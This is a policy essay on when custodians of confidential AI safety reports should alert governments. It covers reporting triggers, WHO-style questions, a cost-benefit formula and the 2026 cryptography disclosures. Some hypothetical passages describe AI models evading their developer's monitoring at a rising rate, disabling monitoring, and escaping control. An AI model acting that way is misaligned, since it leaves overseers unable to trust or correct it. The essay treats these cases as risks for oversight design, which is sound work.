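| Developer | Promise in late 2025 | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | To notify a relevant U.S. government entity | A model needs stronger protections than the company's ASL-2 standard |
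| Google DeepMind | To "aim to share relevant information" with appropriate authorities, where this will help make frontier AI safe | Google judges that a model has reached a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety |
| OpenAI, Meta and xAI | None that the Institute found | None |

ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's name for its graded sets of safeguards. Anthropic's promise is the easier of the two to apply, because the company must already decide which safeguards a model needs, and that decision determines whether it must give notice. The promise also applies before anyone is hurt. But it has no deadline, and its notices become less informative as models improve, because once every new model needs more than the ASL-2 safeguards, officials can't tell from a notice whether a release is exceptionally dangerous or ordinary.

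Google's trigger for sharing information is closer to an emergency, and the company has much more room to avoid it. If Google had built the grid model, it could say that tight laboratory security mitigated the risk, so it did not have to notify anyone. The promise would apply most clearly after the safeguards had failed. Even then, Google promises only to aim to share information, and only where it thinks sharing would help.

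OpenAI has since written its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework sorts models into three tiers by hacking ability. A model reaches the top tier if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The grid model might well qualify. OpenAI uses the tiers to decide what safeguards a model needs and whether to release it, but does not promise to tell a government when a model moves up a tier.

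OpenAI's promise about outside reporting applies to incidents. After one occurs, OpenAI will consider whether the law requires a report, what its voluntary commitments are, and whether any other outreach is "advisable". This permits OpenAI to report but does not commit it to doing so, and it does not cover the grid result, which is not an incident. The framework mentions independent evaluators as people who may advise OpenAI on its models' risks, but it has no provision on what they may tell anyone else.

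The Chinese developer Z.ai told the Institute that it had set up a 24-hour communication protocol and contacts at relevant government agencies for specific risks such as biological or cyber threats. Such a protocol establishes whom to call, which the American promises leave open, though it doesn't oblige the company to call.

A custodian could use even a weak promise. If the developer of the grid model had made a public commitment like Anthropic's, the Forum's staff could ask the developer for a copy of its notice to the government. If no copy arrived, the staff would know that the developer had either broken its promise or decided that the promise did not apply. They would then need their own permission to report, and the Forum has not published one.

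## How a trigger for an imminent AI catastrophe could be set

No law or published agreement specifies when an industry forum or a hired evaluator should warn a government about an AI danger. Researchers have proposed several rules that could help, but most are written for developers, so a forum or evaluator would have to adapt them.

### What researchers have proposed

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers share safety information, including near misses and evidence of dangerous abilities, with governments, one another and independent experts. Developers could take part voluntarily or be required to by law, and a developer that contributed nothing would receive nothing from the others. When the paper was written, a presidential order, since revoked, already required some reporting. The paper doesn't settle on a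 trigger. Developers could report at a fixed time, such as some weeks before a release, or when a model crosses a threshold of ability or risk, which the paper notes might be harder to define. But a fixed time before release wouldn't help with the model that shut down a simulated power grid, because its developer has set no release date.

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a more definite trigger for companies that offer frontier AI systems to the public. Before releasing a system, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the system poses no unacceptable threat. After that, the company would have to tell a government agency about any event that weakens a claim in the case, immediately if possible and within 24 hours of discovery at the latest. The agency would coordinate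 any emergency response. It would then investigate the cause and could order AI companies to improve their safeguards.

Suppose a company has claimed that its system cannot meaningfully help someone without hacking expertise to attack critical infrastructure. It then finds the system guiding a user through an attack on an electrical substation. Under Ortega's rule, the company must report this even if the attack fails, because its claim was wrong. Ortega contrasts this rule with a definition from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, which covers events that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. Staff on call at an AI company may be unable to judge what is plausible if none of them knows how a water plant works. Ortega's rule has the company do much of that thinking before the emergency.

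The rule has gaps, most of which Ortega acknowledges. Companies would have a reason to claim as little as possible, so a government might have to review each case. Ortega also leaves open how strong the evidence against a claim must be, and covers only systems that are already public.

An outside evaluator could adapt this trigger by telling the government whenever its findings contradict what the developer has told officials. This would reveal relatively little, because the government would already have the developer's account. The trigger would be less useful to a forum that only receives messages, because the forum would rarely see the safety case, and the grid model doesn't have one yet.

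*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which draws on interviews with 66 experts, is the only one of these proposals with an obvious place for a custodian. "Finders", such as developers and evaluators, would report dangerous AI abilities to a coordinator, which would pass "noteworthy" reports to the agencies and companies able to respond. The coordinator would ideally be a government office but could be private. Reports of threats that could kill hundreds or thousands of people would go to the president and the National Security Council.

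"Noteworthy" is a weak trigger, and many of the experts complained that existing definitions of dangerous abilities are too vague. Vague wording may lead companies to report too much if they fear penalties for silence, or to withhold a report if they doubt that the law protects it.

One scenario in the proposal closely resembles the grid example. Partway through training, a developer finds that its model can break into critical infrastructure by itself. The federal cybersecurity agency confirms the result and alerts the National Security Council. Agencies then use the model to find and repair weaknesses. A year later a hostile state builds a similar model, but its attacks achieve little. The warning was valuable because it gave defenders a year to prepare, yet no attack was imminent when the developer gave it.

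The most detailed criteria are those of Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. They are meant to help governments and developers decide when an incident needs an international response, and they bind nobody. A flowchart of eight criteria leads to escalation, a milder alert or no action. Three kinds of event skip most of the flowchart and lead straight to escalation:

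- An AI system gives someone expert-level help to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The weights of a model that could greatly increase the risk of misuse leave the developer's secure systems.
- An AI system evades its developer's control.

None of these requires anyone to have been hurt. Gomez and colleagues object to rules that wait for confirmed harm, because a developer can see that its weights have been stolen but usually can't see what the thief does with them. They also point out that developers are often the only ones who can see a danger early, and have the least reason to report it. A custodian that hears from developers can also learn of some dangers early.

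Their framework would still need changes before a custodian could use it. When they tried it on ten real cases, it escalated five, produced alerts for two and discarded three. One discarded case involved OpenAI, which allegedly failed to alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The framework first tests whether AI helped cause the incident, and in this case it treated AI only as a possible source of warning. That test makes sense for classifying AI incidents, but a custodian should first ask whether it knows something officials need to know.

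### Lists, thresholds and judgments

These proposals use three kinds of trigger, which leave different questions for the custodian to answer.

| Kind of trigger | Example | What the custodian must decide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of events | Someone steals the weights of a dangerous model | Whether the event happened | Misses dangers that nobody listed |
| Measured threshold | A model shuts down a standard simulated grid in half of its attempts | Whether the test was sound | Goes out of date, and a developer can avoid the test |
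| Judgment of imminent danger | A catastrophe is likely soon unless officials act | How likely, how bad and how soon | Reasonable people disagree, and contributors can't predict the answer |

A list is the easiest kind of trigger to apply, but it usually still requires some judgment. For example, the theft trigger proposed by Gomez and colleagues depends on how dangerous the stolen model is. A custodian could decide this in advance by keeping a register of the models whose theft would meet the trigger.

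Thresholds based on test results may be less objective than they look, because different companies' tests may not be comparable. Some of the experts interviewed for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* said that an evaluation built for one company's model can't always be used on another's. If one developer's simulated power grid has weaker defenses than its rival's, the same success rate on both doesn't show that the models are equally capable. Thresholds also need regular revision as models improve, as does Anthropic's trigger for notifying the government.

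Judgment is the only one of the three that can cover a danger nobody foresaw. But it gives contributors the least certainty and leaves the custodian's staff most exposed to pressure. A custodian could use a short list for the clearest emergencies and judgment for everything else, as governments do when reporting disease outbreaks.

### The World Health Organization's four questions

The International Health Regulations set out when a country must tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about an outbreak or another danger to public health. The current text is in the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies* (2024). A country must always report a case of smallpox, polio caused by a wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, or SARS. For other events that might concern the rest of the world, including illnesses of unknown cause, its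 officials ask four questions:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the country must notify WHO. The questions can cover events that no list of diseases would include. By December 2011, the 24 American reports posted on WHO's secure website included an oil spill and contaminated heparin, a blood thinner, according to *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*.

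A country must notify WHO of any event that *may* be an international emergency. WHO's Director-General later decides whether it is one, after consulting the country and a committee of experts. Similarly, an AI custodian's staff could decide whether a danger was serious enough for officials to look at, and leave officials to decide whether it was an emergency.

In *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2012), Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues tested the four questions on 175 past events. An investigator answered the questions for each event using only what people knew at the time. Three experts who did not see those answers then judged, with hindsight, which events had been of international concern. The test had flagged 44 of the 46 events they identified, but also 80 of the other 129, so nearly two-thirds of the events it flagged were false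 alarms.

The investigator's answers matched the experts' view for 96% of events on trade restrictions, 81% on international spread, 58% on whether the event was unusual, and only 50% on whether it was serious. A custodian should therefore be wary of a trigger that depends mainly on whether a danger seems serious and new.

An AI version could begin with the three immediate triggers from Gomez and colleagues as its list. For other dangers, the custodian's staff might ask:

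1. Could this kill many people or disable critical infrastructure?
2. Is it much worse than what the developer has already told the government?
3. Could the danger soon be beyond the developer's control, through theft, release or a rival's similar model?
4. Would officials or the people at risk lose valuable time if the custodian waited?

For the grid model, the answer to all four questions is yes. A rule that required any two yes answers would also catch many ordinary releases, because each new frontier model tends to be somewhat surprising and more dangerous than the last. Staff could instead require a yes to the fourth question and to at least two of the others. This would exclude a model that was somewhat better at hacking but whose developer was due to brief officials the following week.

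WHO also has something like an escalation rule. It normally doesn't share a country's reports with other countries, but it may once it has declared an emergency or confirmed international spread. It may also share them if control measures are unlikely to work or the country cannot carry them out. An AI custodian could likewise ask whether the developer can contain the danger alone. The developer could do this by locking down a model that is still in its laboratory, but not if a copy has been stolen.

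### How likely the danger has to be

Even with good questions, the staff will often be unsure whether a danger is real. How sure they need to be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *B* the harm that telling the government would prevent if the danger is real, *F* the harm from a false alarm, and *L* the value of the future reports that the custodian would lose by telling.

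If the custodian tells the government, it gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *F* with probability 1 − *p*. It loses *L* either way. The expected gain is therefore:

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*F* − *L*

This is positive when:

*p* > (*F* + *L*) / (*B* + *F*)

The figures in these examples are illustrative, not measured. If *B* is 1,000, *F* is 20 and *L* is 30, the threshold is 50/1,020, or about 4.9%. Above that probability, the custodian should speak even if it thinks the danger is probably not real. The table shows how changing only *L* affects the threshold.

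| Value of lost reports (*L*) | Probability above which telling the government pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% |
| 30 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 11.8% |
| 300 | 31.4% |
| 1,000 | Never pays |

The Frontier Model Forum objects to linking information sharing with reporting, which amounts to claiming that *L* is large. The evidence from aviation and therapy is too weak to show which row is right for an AI forum. But if the developer must report the danger anyway, *L* should be small, so a custodian could reasonably act on weaker evidence.

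The formula is even more sensitive to *B*. If *B* is 100,000 and the other figures stay at their starting values, the threshold falls to 0.05%, or one chance in 2,000. *B* is only the part of the disaster that a warning would avert, which is zero if officials already know or can do nothing. It would be a mistake to set *B* equal to the size of the whole disaster, because someone could then justify reporting almost anything by imagining a large enough one.

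The model leaves out several other factors. Contributors may forgive a disclosure that turns out to be justified, so *L* could be lower for real dangers than for false alarms. A custodian that hid a warning before a disaster might lose public trust or face a much harsher law. Some of the lost reports result from having a rule at all, whatever the custodian does in a particular case. Each additional person who learns about a dangerous ability could also leak it.

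The formula also treats the decision as all or nothing, although a custodian could first send a warning that doesn't name the developer, which would damage trust less. For these reasons, the formula is more useful for setting a standard in advance than for deciding in the moment, when nobody can tell a 3% chance from a 6% one.

### Why most alarms would be false

Estimating *p* is especially hard because real catastrophes are rare. Suppose a custodian receives 100,000 reports, of which 100 describe real catastrophic dangers. Its screening catches 90% of the real dangers and wrongly flags 1% of the other reports.

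| | Real danger | No real danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| All reports | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are real. The screen is quite accurate, but harmless reports are so numerous that even the 1% it wrongly flags far outnumber the real dangers.

An 8% chance is still above the 4.9% threshold, so the formula would have the custodian pass on every alarm, including 999 false ones. *L* would then be unlikely to stay at 30. If *L*, the harm from lost reports, rose above about 64 per disclosure, passing on every alarm would do more harm than good. Officials might also stop taking the warnings seriously, which would reduce *B*.

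A second, independent check would reduce false alarms. If it confirmed 90% of the real dangers the first check caught and only 5% of the false alarms, the custodian would be left with 81 real dangers and about 50 false alarms, so 62% of the alarms that passed both checks would be real. But the two checks together would miss 19 of the 100 real dangers.

More than a third of the alarms that WHO's four questions raised in Edelstein and colleagues' test were real, a higher share than for the first screen, but only because more than a quarter of the events in the sample were real. The questions wrongly flagged 62% of the other events, compared with 1% in the AI example. Applied to the 100,000 reports at the same error rates, they would produce about 62,000 alarms, of which only one in 650 would be real. An AI custodian that adopted the questions would therefore need to filter out trivial reports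 before applying them.

No AI forum is likely to receive 100,000 reports. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* expects its coordinator to handle between 100 and 1,000 a year. With 1,000 reports and the same rates as in the AI example, the screen would raise about 11 alarms a year, and on average one would be real. A small staff could investigate each alarm closely, but with so few alarms, it would take years to find out whether the screen worked.

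### What is wrong with "imminent"

Many existing rules and proposals, including the House's FRONTIER Act and California's 24-hour rule, limit emergency disclosure to imminent dangers. This limit reassures contributors because it suggests that the custodian will disclose information only in rare emergencies. But it can make the custodian wait too long, both when a danger appears suddenly and when it grows slowly.

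In the earlier example of a suspected theft, by noon on Monday the forum's staff think a thief probably has the grid model. They know of no planned attack, and the thief might want to sell the weights, might need weeks to get the model running, or might never use it. The developer's lawyer could reasonably argue that no catastrophe is imminent. But Monday is the best time to trace the file, and by the time anyone learns of a planned attack, there may be copies in several countries.

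Gomez and colleagues would escalate the theft as soon as someone confirmed it, if the model were dangerous enough. They also propose a useful rule for uncertain cases in which the harm might be irreversible: whoever assesses the incident should assume the worst outcome consistent with the first reports, and lower the estimate only as evidence comes in. Copying a file can't be undone, so under this rule the forum would have to treat the theft as severe while the developer checked its backup program.

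A slow loss of control is harder to recognize. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Such scenarios develop at different speeds, and experts disagree widely about how likely they are. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) found only weak plausibility for most components of such a scenario. It advised policymakers to treat this finding as a baseline for monitoring, not as an upper limit on the risk.

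Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that an evaluator tests a model that a developer uses for its research. In January the model evades the developer's monitoring in one of every 1,000 test tasks, and the rate rises by 25% each month. By the following January the model evades monitoring in about 15 of every 1,000 tasks, and the developer has put it in charge of maintaining the monitoring software. The evaluator could not have said in any single month that a catastrophe was imminent. By the time the evaluator could say so, the developer might no longer be able to trust its monitoring.

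*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* describes some experts' warning of a "frog-in-boiling-water" crisis, in which small increases in ability add up while everyone waits for a sudden jump. The evaluator could avoid this by comparing each result with a fixed starting point. For this model, a rule that required the rate to reach five times its January level would apply in September, even though the rate never doubles in a month.

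A forum could also look for patterns across companies. Gomez and colleagues recommend assessing minor incidents together when they share a cause and occur within a set period. For example, three developers might each report one case of a model disabling its monitoring and consider it minor. The forum's staff could connect the three cases if the companies described them in similar enough terms.

A trigger based on "imminent" harm is flawed because it accounts for how soon the harm will come but not for how long people need to prepare. If a rival is six months from building a model like the grid model, and grid operators need six months to repair their systems, the operators need the warning today. According to *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, defenders have time as long as hostile actors either don't know that an ability exists or can't get a model that has it. Watching for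 events that end this period, such as a theft, a leak or a rival's similar result, is easier for a custodian than predicting an attack.

Imminence would be more useful for setting the deadline than as the trigger. The custodian should tell officials if waiting would leave them with less time they could use. It should phone them immediately if a delay of hours would matter, but it can check the evidence thoroughly and send a written report if only a delay of months would.

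### Who decides, and how quickly

For an event on the fixed list, one staff member on duty should be able to decide alone, because a second opinion would add little but delay. Answering the four questions takes more expertise. A forum could give them to three reviewers who have no ties to its members, including at least one reviewer who understands the systems under threat. Each would write down an estimate of *p* before hearing the others', so that the most senior reviewer didn't influence the rest. The developer could present evidence but not vote.

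WHO's regulations give national officials 48 hours to assess an urgent report, and 24 hours after the assessment to notify WHO. The 48-hour limit prevents the open-ended deliberation that the House bill allows its verifiers. An AI custodian could adopt the same limits, giving its reviewers 48 hours from a report's arrival to answer the four questions. If the reviewers missed that deadline, the information would go to the government with a note that they had not reached a conclusion. Events on the list would need a limit of a few hours.

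Time limits don't guarantee that people will use the test promptly. In *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, which covered the national officials responsible for notifying WHO, about 5% of respondents had at some point decided not to report a possible emergency. One explained that the officials had applied the test late, and another suggested "maybe fear of its impact" as the reason. If the information were passed on automatically when time ran out, a nervous official could not prevent a report by doing nothing.

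How much the custodian should verify before telling the government depends on how much the delay would reduce the benefit of a warning. With the same illustrative values for *B*, *F* and *L* as before, immediately reporting an alarm that has an 8% chance of being real is worth about 32 on average. Suppose a day's investigation would show for certain whether the danger was real. Waiting for the result would be worth about 78 if the delay did no harm, because the custodian would avoid every false alarm, but only about 22 if the delay destroyed 70% of the benefit. The two choices are equally good when the delay destroys slightly under 58% of the benefit.

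The evaluator that noticed a slow rise in evasion should therefore investigate for a day, and probably several more, before calling officials. In the suspected theft, waiting a day could easily lose more than half the benefit of calling, so the forum should call first and investigate afterwards. Gomez and colleagues recommend that people record their confidence as high, medium or low and keep gathering evidence. The forum could tell officials on Monday that a theft was likely but unconfirmed, and that the developer blamed its backup software.

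WHO's rules for checking reports from outsiders would suit less urgent cases. Before acting on a rumor of an outbreak, WHO must ask the country concerned to verify it, and the country has 24 hours to give at least an initial reply. If the country then declines WHO's help, WHO should still tell other countries what it knows when the danger is great enough. A forum could give a developer a day to correct or explain a report, and treat silence as a reason to tell governments.

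A forum without access to the model could only partly verify a report. Its staff could ask the developer for logs of the simulated attack, and check whether the simulation used the same software as real grids and whether someone had left a password where the model could find it. These checks would catch an exaggerated or mistaken report within a day or two. But only someone able to run the model could confirm that it would succeed against a different grid.

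## Which authority receives the information and what it may do with it

An industry forum can't run the model that shut down a simulated power grid, but some government offices could. Others are better placed to trace a thief or warn grid operators. The forum's report might lead to a repaired grid, a fine, a criminal trial or a secret weapon, depending on which office receives it. Contributors will therefore care about who receives the report at least as much as what triggers the duty to report.

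### Five kinds of recipient

| Recipient | What it can do quickly | Power over the contributor | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency office, such as California's Office of Emergency Services | Warn utilities, hospitals and local officials | Little of its own | Moderate, if the law exempts its files from records requests |
| Regulator, such as the European AI Office | Demand information and order changes to a model | Strong, including fines | Moderate, though enforcement tends to become public |
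| Technical institute, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Test the model and judge whether the danger is real | None | Depends on its agreements with developers |
| Police | Trace a stolen file, seize computers, arrest suspects | Strong, through prosecutors | High during an investigation, low at a trial |
| Intelligence agency, such as the National Security Agency (NSA) | Assess advanced attacks and look for foreign thieves | Little formal power, but a lot of influence | Very high, even towards other officials |

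A technical institute is the closest of the five to NASA's role in aviation, because it has expertise and can't punish anyone. It would suit the grid model while the model is still in the laboratory and the main question is whether the attack would work on a real grid. But an institute can't stop a release or arrest a thief. If the weights have probably left the laboratory, the forum needs to tell the police, and perhaps an intelligence agency if the server is abroad.

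The forum's staff shouldn't have to decide which authority to tell after they learn of a danger. Their rule could assign a recipient to each kind of danger in advance, or name a single government desk that must forward reports to the right office. The single desk is simpler for the custodian but harder for contributors to trust, since they don't know where their information will end up.

Choosing an unthreatening recipient may also achieve less than it seems to. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models for dangers and handle an encryption crisis. That is a journalist's judgment, and CAISI does test models. But if it is roughly right, an institute that received a frightening report about hacking would soon ask the NSA for help.

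### Protections that travel with the information

An AI version of the FAA's ban on using pilots' reports to punish them would need to allow emergency action. Suppose the forum tells officials that the grid model's weights are on a poorly protected server. Officials should be able to order the developer to move the weights that night. A use restriction could still bar officials from fining the developer for the weeks the server was exposed, unless they prove the lapse with other evidence.

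This would reassure the developer only partly, because an order to delay a product can cost far more than a fine. The restriction would also achieve little if it bound only the desk, so it has to bind any regulator or prosecutor to whom the desk forwards the report.

Limiting who sees a report makes a leak less likely, but grid operators can't repair a weakness that nobody tells them about. The custodian could write one version for operators that describes the equipment at risk without naming the developer, and a full version for a short list of officials.

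The custodian also needs protection from lawsuits. A developer might sue it for breaking a promise of confidentiality, and a company that shut down equipment because of a mistaken warning might sue over the losses. A statute could protect good-faith disclosures to the recipients the rule names. That protection should exclude reports the custodian knew to be false, because otherwise a forum could hurt a member it disliked with a false report and avoid liability.

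### Public-records requests and the INPO reports

Anyone may request a US federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act's Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and "confidential" commercial or financial information that it obtained from someone outside government. The leading case on voluntary safety reports concerns INPO, the nuclear industry's private inspection body.

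The Critical Mass Energy Project, a group critical of nuclear power, wanted safety reports that INPO had voluntarily given the NRC, the industry's regulator, on the understanding that the NRC would not publish them. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1991), the full D.C. Circuit threw out a panel's ruling and agreed to rehear the case. According to the legal reporter ELR's summary, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*, the full court decided on August 21, 1992 that Exemption 4 protected the reports.

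Until then the court had used the test from *National Parks*, an earlier case. Information was confidential if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future, or would substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. In *Critical Mass* the court kept that test for information the government had required. Information supplied voluntarily only had to be of a kind the supplier would customarily keep from the public, and INPO's reports easily met that test.

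Under this distinction, if an escalation rule permitted a custodian to report but did not require it, the report would have been voluntary and the easier test for withholding it would have applied. A duty to report would have triggered the harder test. Legislators who imposed a duty to make sure that officials heard about a danger would therefore have made it easier for journalists and competitors to read the report.

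The group also objected that an agency and an industry could hide information from the public by agreeing that the industry would "voluntarily" submit what the agency could have demanded. The court answered that the Act does not require agencies to use their powers in the way that gives the public the most records. That is probably the right reading of the Act, but it does not remove the risk the group described. An AI regulator that wanted to keep its dealings with developers quiet could likewise ask for a briefing instead of requiring a report.

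The Supreme Court changed the test for "confidential" commercial information under FOIA in 2019. A South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual grocery stores took in through the food-stamp program. Gorsuch (2019) wrote for the majority in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* that "confidential" should have its ordinary meaning. The Court dropped the requirement of substantial competitive harm, as Akin Gump's *Confidential Commercial or Financial Information Is Exempt from FOIA* (2019) explains. Information now counts as confidential if its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

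The vote was 6–3, with Justice Breyer dissenting in part, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. He agreed that the old standard was too strict but would still have required some genuine harm to the owner's business. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, defends the old standard as a workable balance in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* and warns that the broad reading puts more information at risk of being withheld.

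The main change for an AI custodian is that the new definition applies whether or not the information was given voluntarily, so a duty to report no longer reduces the contributor's secrecy by much. Telling other forum members shouldn't defeat the claim to confidentiality either, provided they have promised to keep the information private. INPO's reports also circulated among utilities.

The Justice Department's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* quotes the Supreme Court's holding that information is confidential "at least where" the owner has the government's assurance of confidentiality. The Court left open what happens without that assurance. Staff who phone officials about a theft won't stop to negotiate one, so the forum should obtain a standing written assurance beforehand.

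Exemption 4 has other limits. It covers commercial and financial information, and an evaluator's measurement of how often a model evades monitoring may not clearly be either. Since 2016, an agency may withhold a record only if it also reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. The exemption only lets the agency refuse a request. It doesn't restrict what officials do with the information, and the Act gives them no authority to withhold it from Congress.

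### The cryptography disclosures of 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI told the American government about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. As far as is publicly known, the weaknesses had not yet hurt anybody. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said the companies had "promptly reported" them. The companies had since consulted officials closely about what to disclose and when. The case involved no custodian, so it is relevant to the choice of recipient but not to how a custodian should decide to speak.

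VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told both the NSA and CAISI about their progress. The private conversations had been going on since summer, and the secret was kept for months.

On December 2, the NSA, the White House cyber office and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, announced in a joint statement that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". In its own release that day, the NSA called the discoveries, combined with existing concerns about quantum computing, "a significant threat". It told owners of the government's most sensitive systems to immediately speed up their move to newer encryption.

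The two announcements that *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) presents together are compatible, although they sound different. Adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, so a weakness that nobody can exploit today may still be a good reason to hurry.

On December 3 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Any further work was to go to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters then reported that Google had paused too. Its story, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two unnamed sources who say that Google's research nearly stopped in November. One of them says that Anthropic had been on hold since October.

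The same sources say the NSA is considering a requirement that people in the industry hold security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and that the agency get a "first look" at significant findings. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

The companies' joint statement announces no pause. The companies say they have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and are adding safeguards to stop models from helping to develop new attacks. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries, which seems to be a polite objection to something. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that on December 8 the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause. Three news organizations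 reported a request, citing unnamed people, so the NSA probably made some kind of request, but its terms and how free the companies felt to refuse remain unclear.

If the reports are right, the companies may have lost weeks of research because they reported a discovery, even though nobody fined them and no official leaked their methods. A ban on using reports for punishment would not have helped, since a request isn't a penalty. One of Reuters' sources estimated that Anthropic lost nearly two months, at a time when some estimates place Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. A developer that makes another such discovery will take that into account when deciding whether to report it. One partial remedy would be to require officials to put any request that follows a confidential report in writing, with a reason and an end date.

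### What a government can do with a secret

There is a reasonable case for what officials did. Publishing a weakness shows attackers where to look, and replacing encryption across an economy takes years, so keeping the findings quiet gave officials time to prepare instructions. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials also feared China could steal the work, which would make a pause sensible even if the companies disliked it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to make the decisions about it. He has an interest in good relations with the government, but he was accepting a limit on his own company.

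VandeHei adds that the NSA's warning came sooner than even the companies had expected. This is some evidence that the agency was not trying to hide the findings, although some of the people at risk had by then gone months without hearing about them.

The NSA's two jobs can conflict. It describes its work as covering both foreign signals intelligence and cybersecurity, so it breaks other countries' codes and protects American ones. Other countries and Americans may use the same encryption. If the agency keeps a weakness in it secret, Americans stay exposed. Once everyone has replaced the weak system, the agency can no longer exploit it. Power grids pose the same problem. An agency that learned how the grid model works might want to keep the technique secret for use against a foreign grid, while American operators went on running the same vulnerable equipment.

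In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) asks whether the NSA knew about the weaknesses before the companies reported them. Only people with access to classified information can answer that. No public evidence shows that the agency knew, or that it has exploited what the companies told it. The United States has an interagency procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose such flaws or keep them secret, but Soghoian considers its scales "tilted".

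Soghoian, a security researcher who opposes the NSA's role here, also says secrecy has limited public debate. As he understands it, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to the most important event in their field if they speak. He wants officials to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and he wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to speak for the government. NIST, which houses CAISI and sets civilian encryption standards, issued a statement on December 3 (NIST (2026)). Soghoian notes that it identifies no affected system and doesn't seem to address the private disclosures. Rumors have spread in the absence of details, and he fears they will push organizations into rushed upgrades that break things.

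His complaint about silence is fair, but more detail could have helped attackers. He himself says the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, gave out the most useful technical information of anyone involved. Officials can tell people what to replace without explaining how to attack it.

A government could also use secret reports against rival states or companies it dislikes. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and he compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". He approves of it on the whole, and the models may have been dangerous. But if officials delayed a company's model because of what a forum had told them, outsiders could not check whether the reason was danger or favoritism. A European developer might refuse to join a forum whose reports went to American intelligence agencies.

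Even a government with good intentions may overestimate how much secrecy achieves. Foreign companies can do research that Americans are barred from doing, and Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". This argument is strongest for discoveries that others can make independently, as Anthropic and OpenAI each did. It is weaker for model theft, because someone without a copy of a model can't easily rebuild it.

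### Making misuse harder

| Remedy | Misuse it makes harder | Cost in speed | Cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second recipient with a different job | Burying or exploiting the warning | Minutes, if both get the same message | More people who could leak it |
| Notice to a few legislators | Secret pressure on companies, long silences | None, if it follows the report | Someone might leak it for political advantage |
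| A log of each report and the response | Denying later what officials knew | Minutes | A record worth stealing |
| Publication after a set period | Burying the warning for good | None at first | Total in the end |

A second recipient helps only if its interests differ from the first's. The companies reportedly told CAISI as well as the NSA, but both answer to the same president. In the grid case, CISA would be a better second recipient because it defends infrastructure and has no role in attacking foreign grids, though it is also part of the executive branch. The House's FRONTIER Act sends a verifier's emergency report to state attorneys general who opt in. They are independent of the federal government, but developers may fear them more because they are prosecutors.

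Legislators can question an agency about work that is kept secret from the public. American law already lets the president limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight congressional leaders, and a similarly small group could receive notice of escalated AI reports within a few days. The group would need a technical adviser so that it did not have to rely on the agency to explain those notices.

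A log is the least burdensome of the four. It would record what the custodian sent, when, to whom, and what officials asked the developer to do. An inspector outside the agency could review it once a year. In the cryptography case, the companies are withholding their exact discovery timelines, so the public can't tell how long officials had the findings before warning anyone. An inspector could learn this from a log without publishing the dates. The log couldn't show what the NSA had discovered by itself years earlier.

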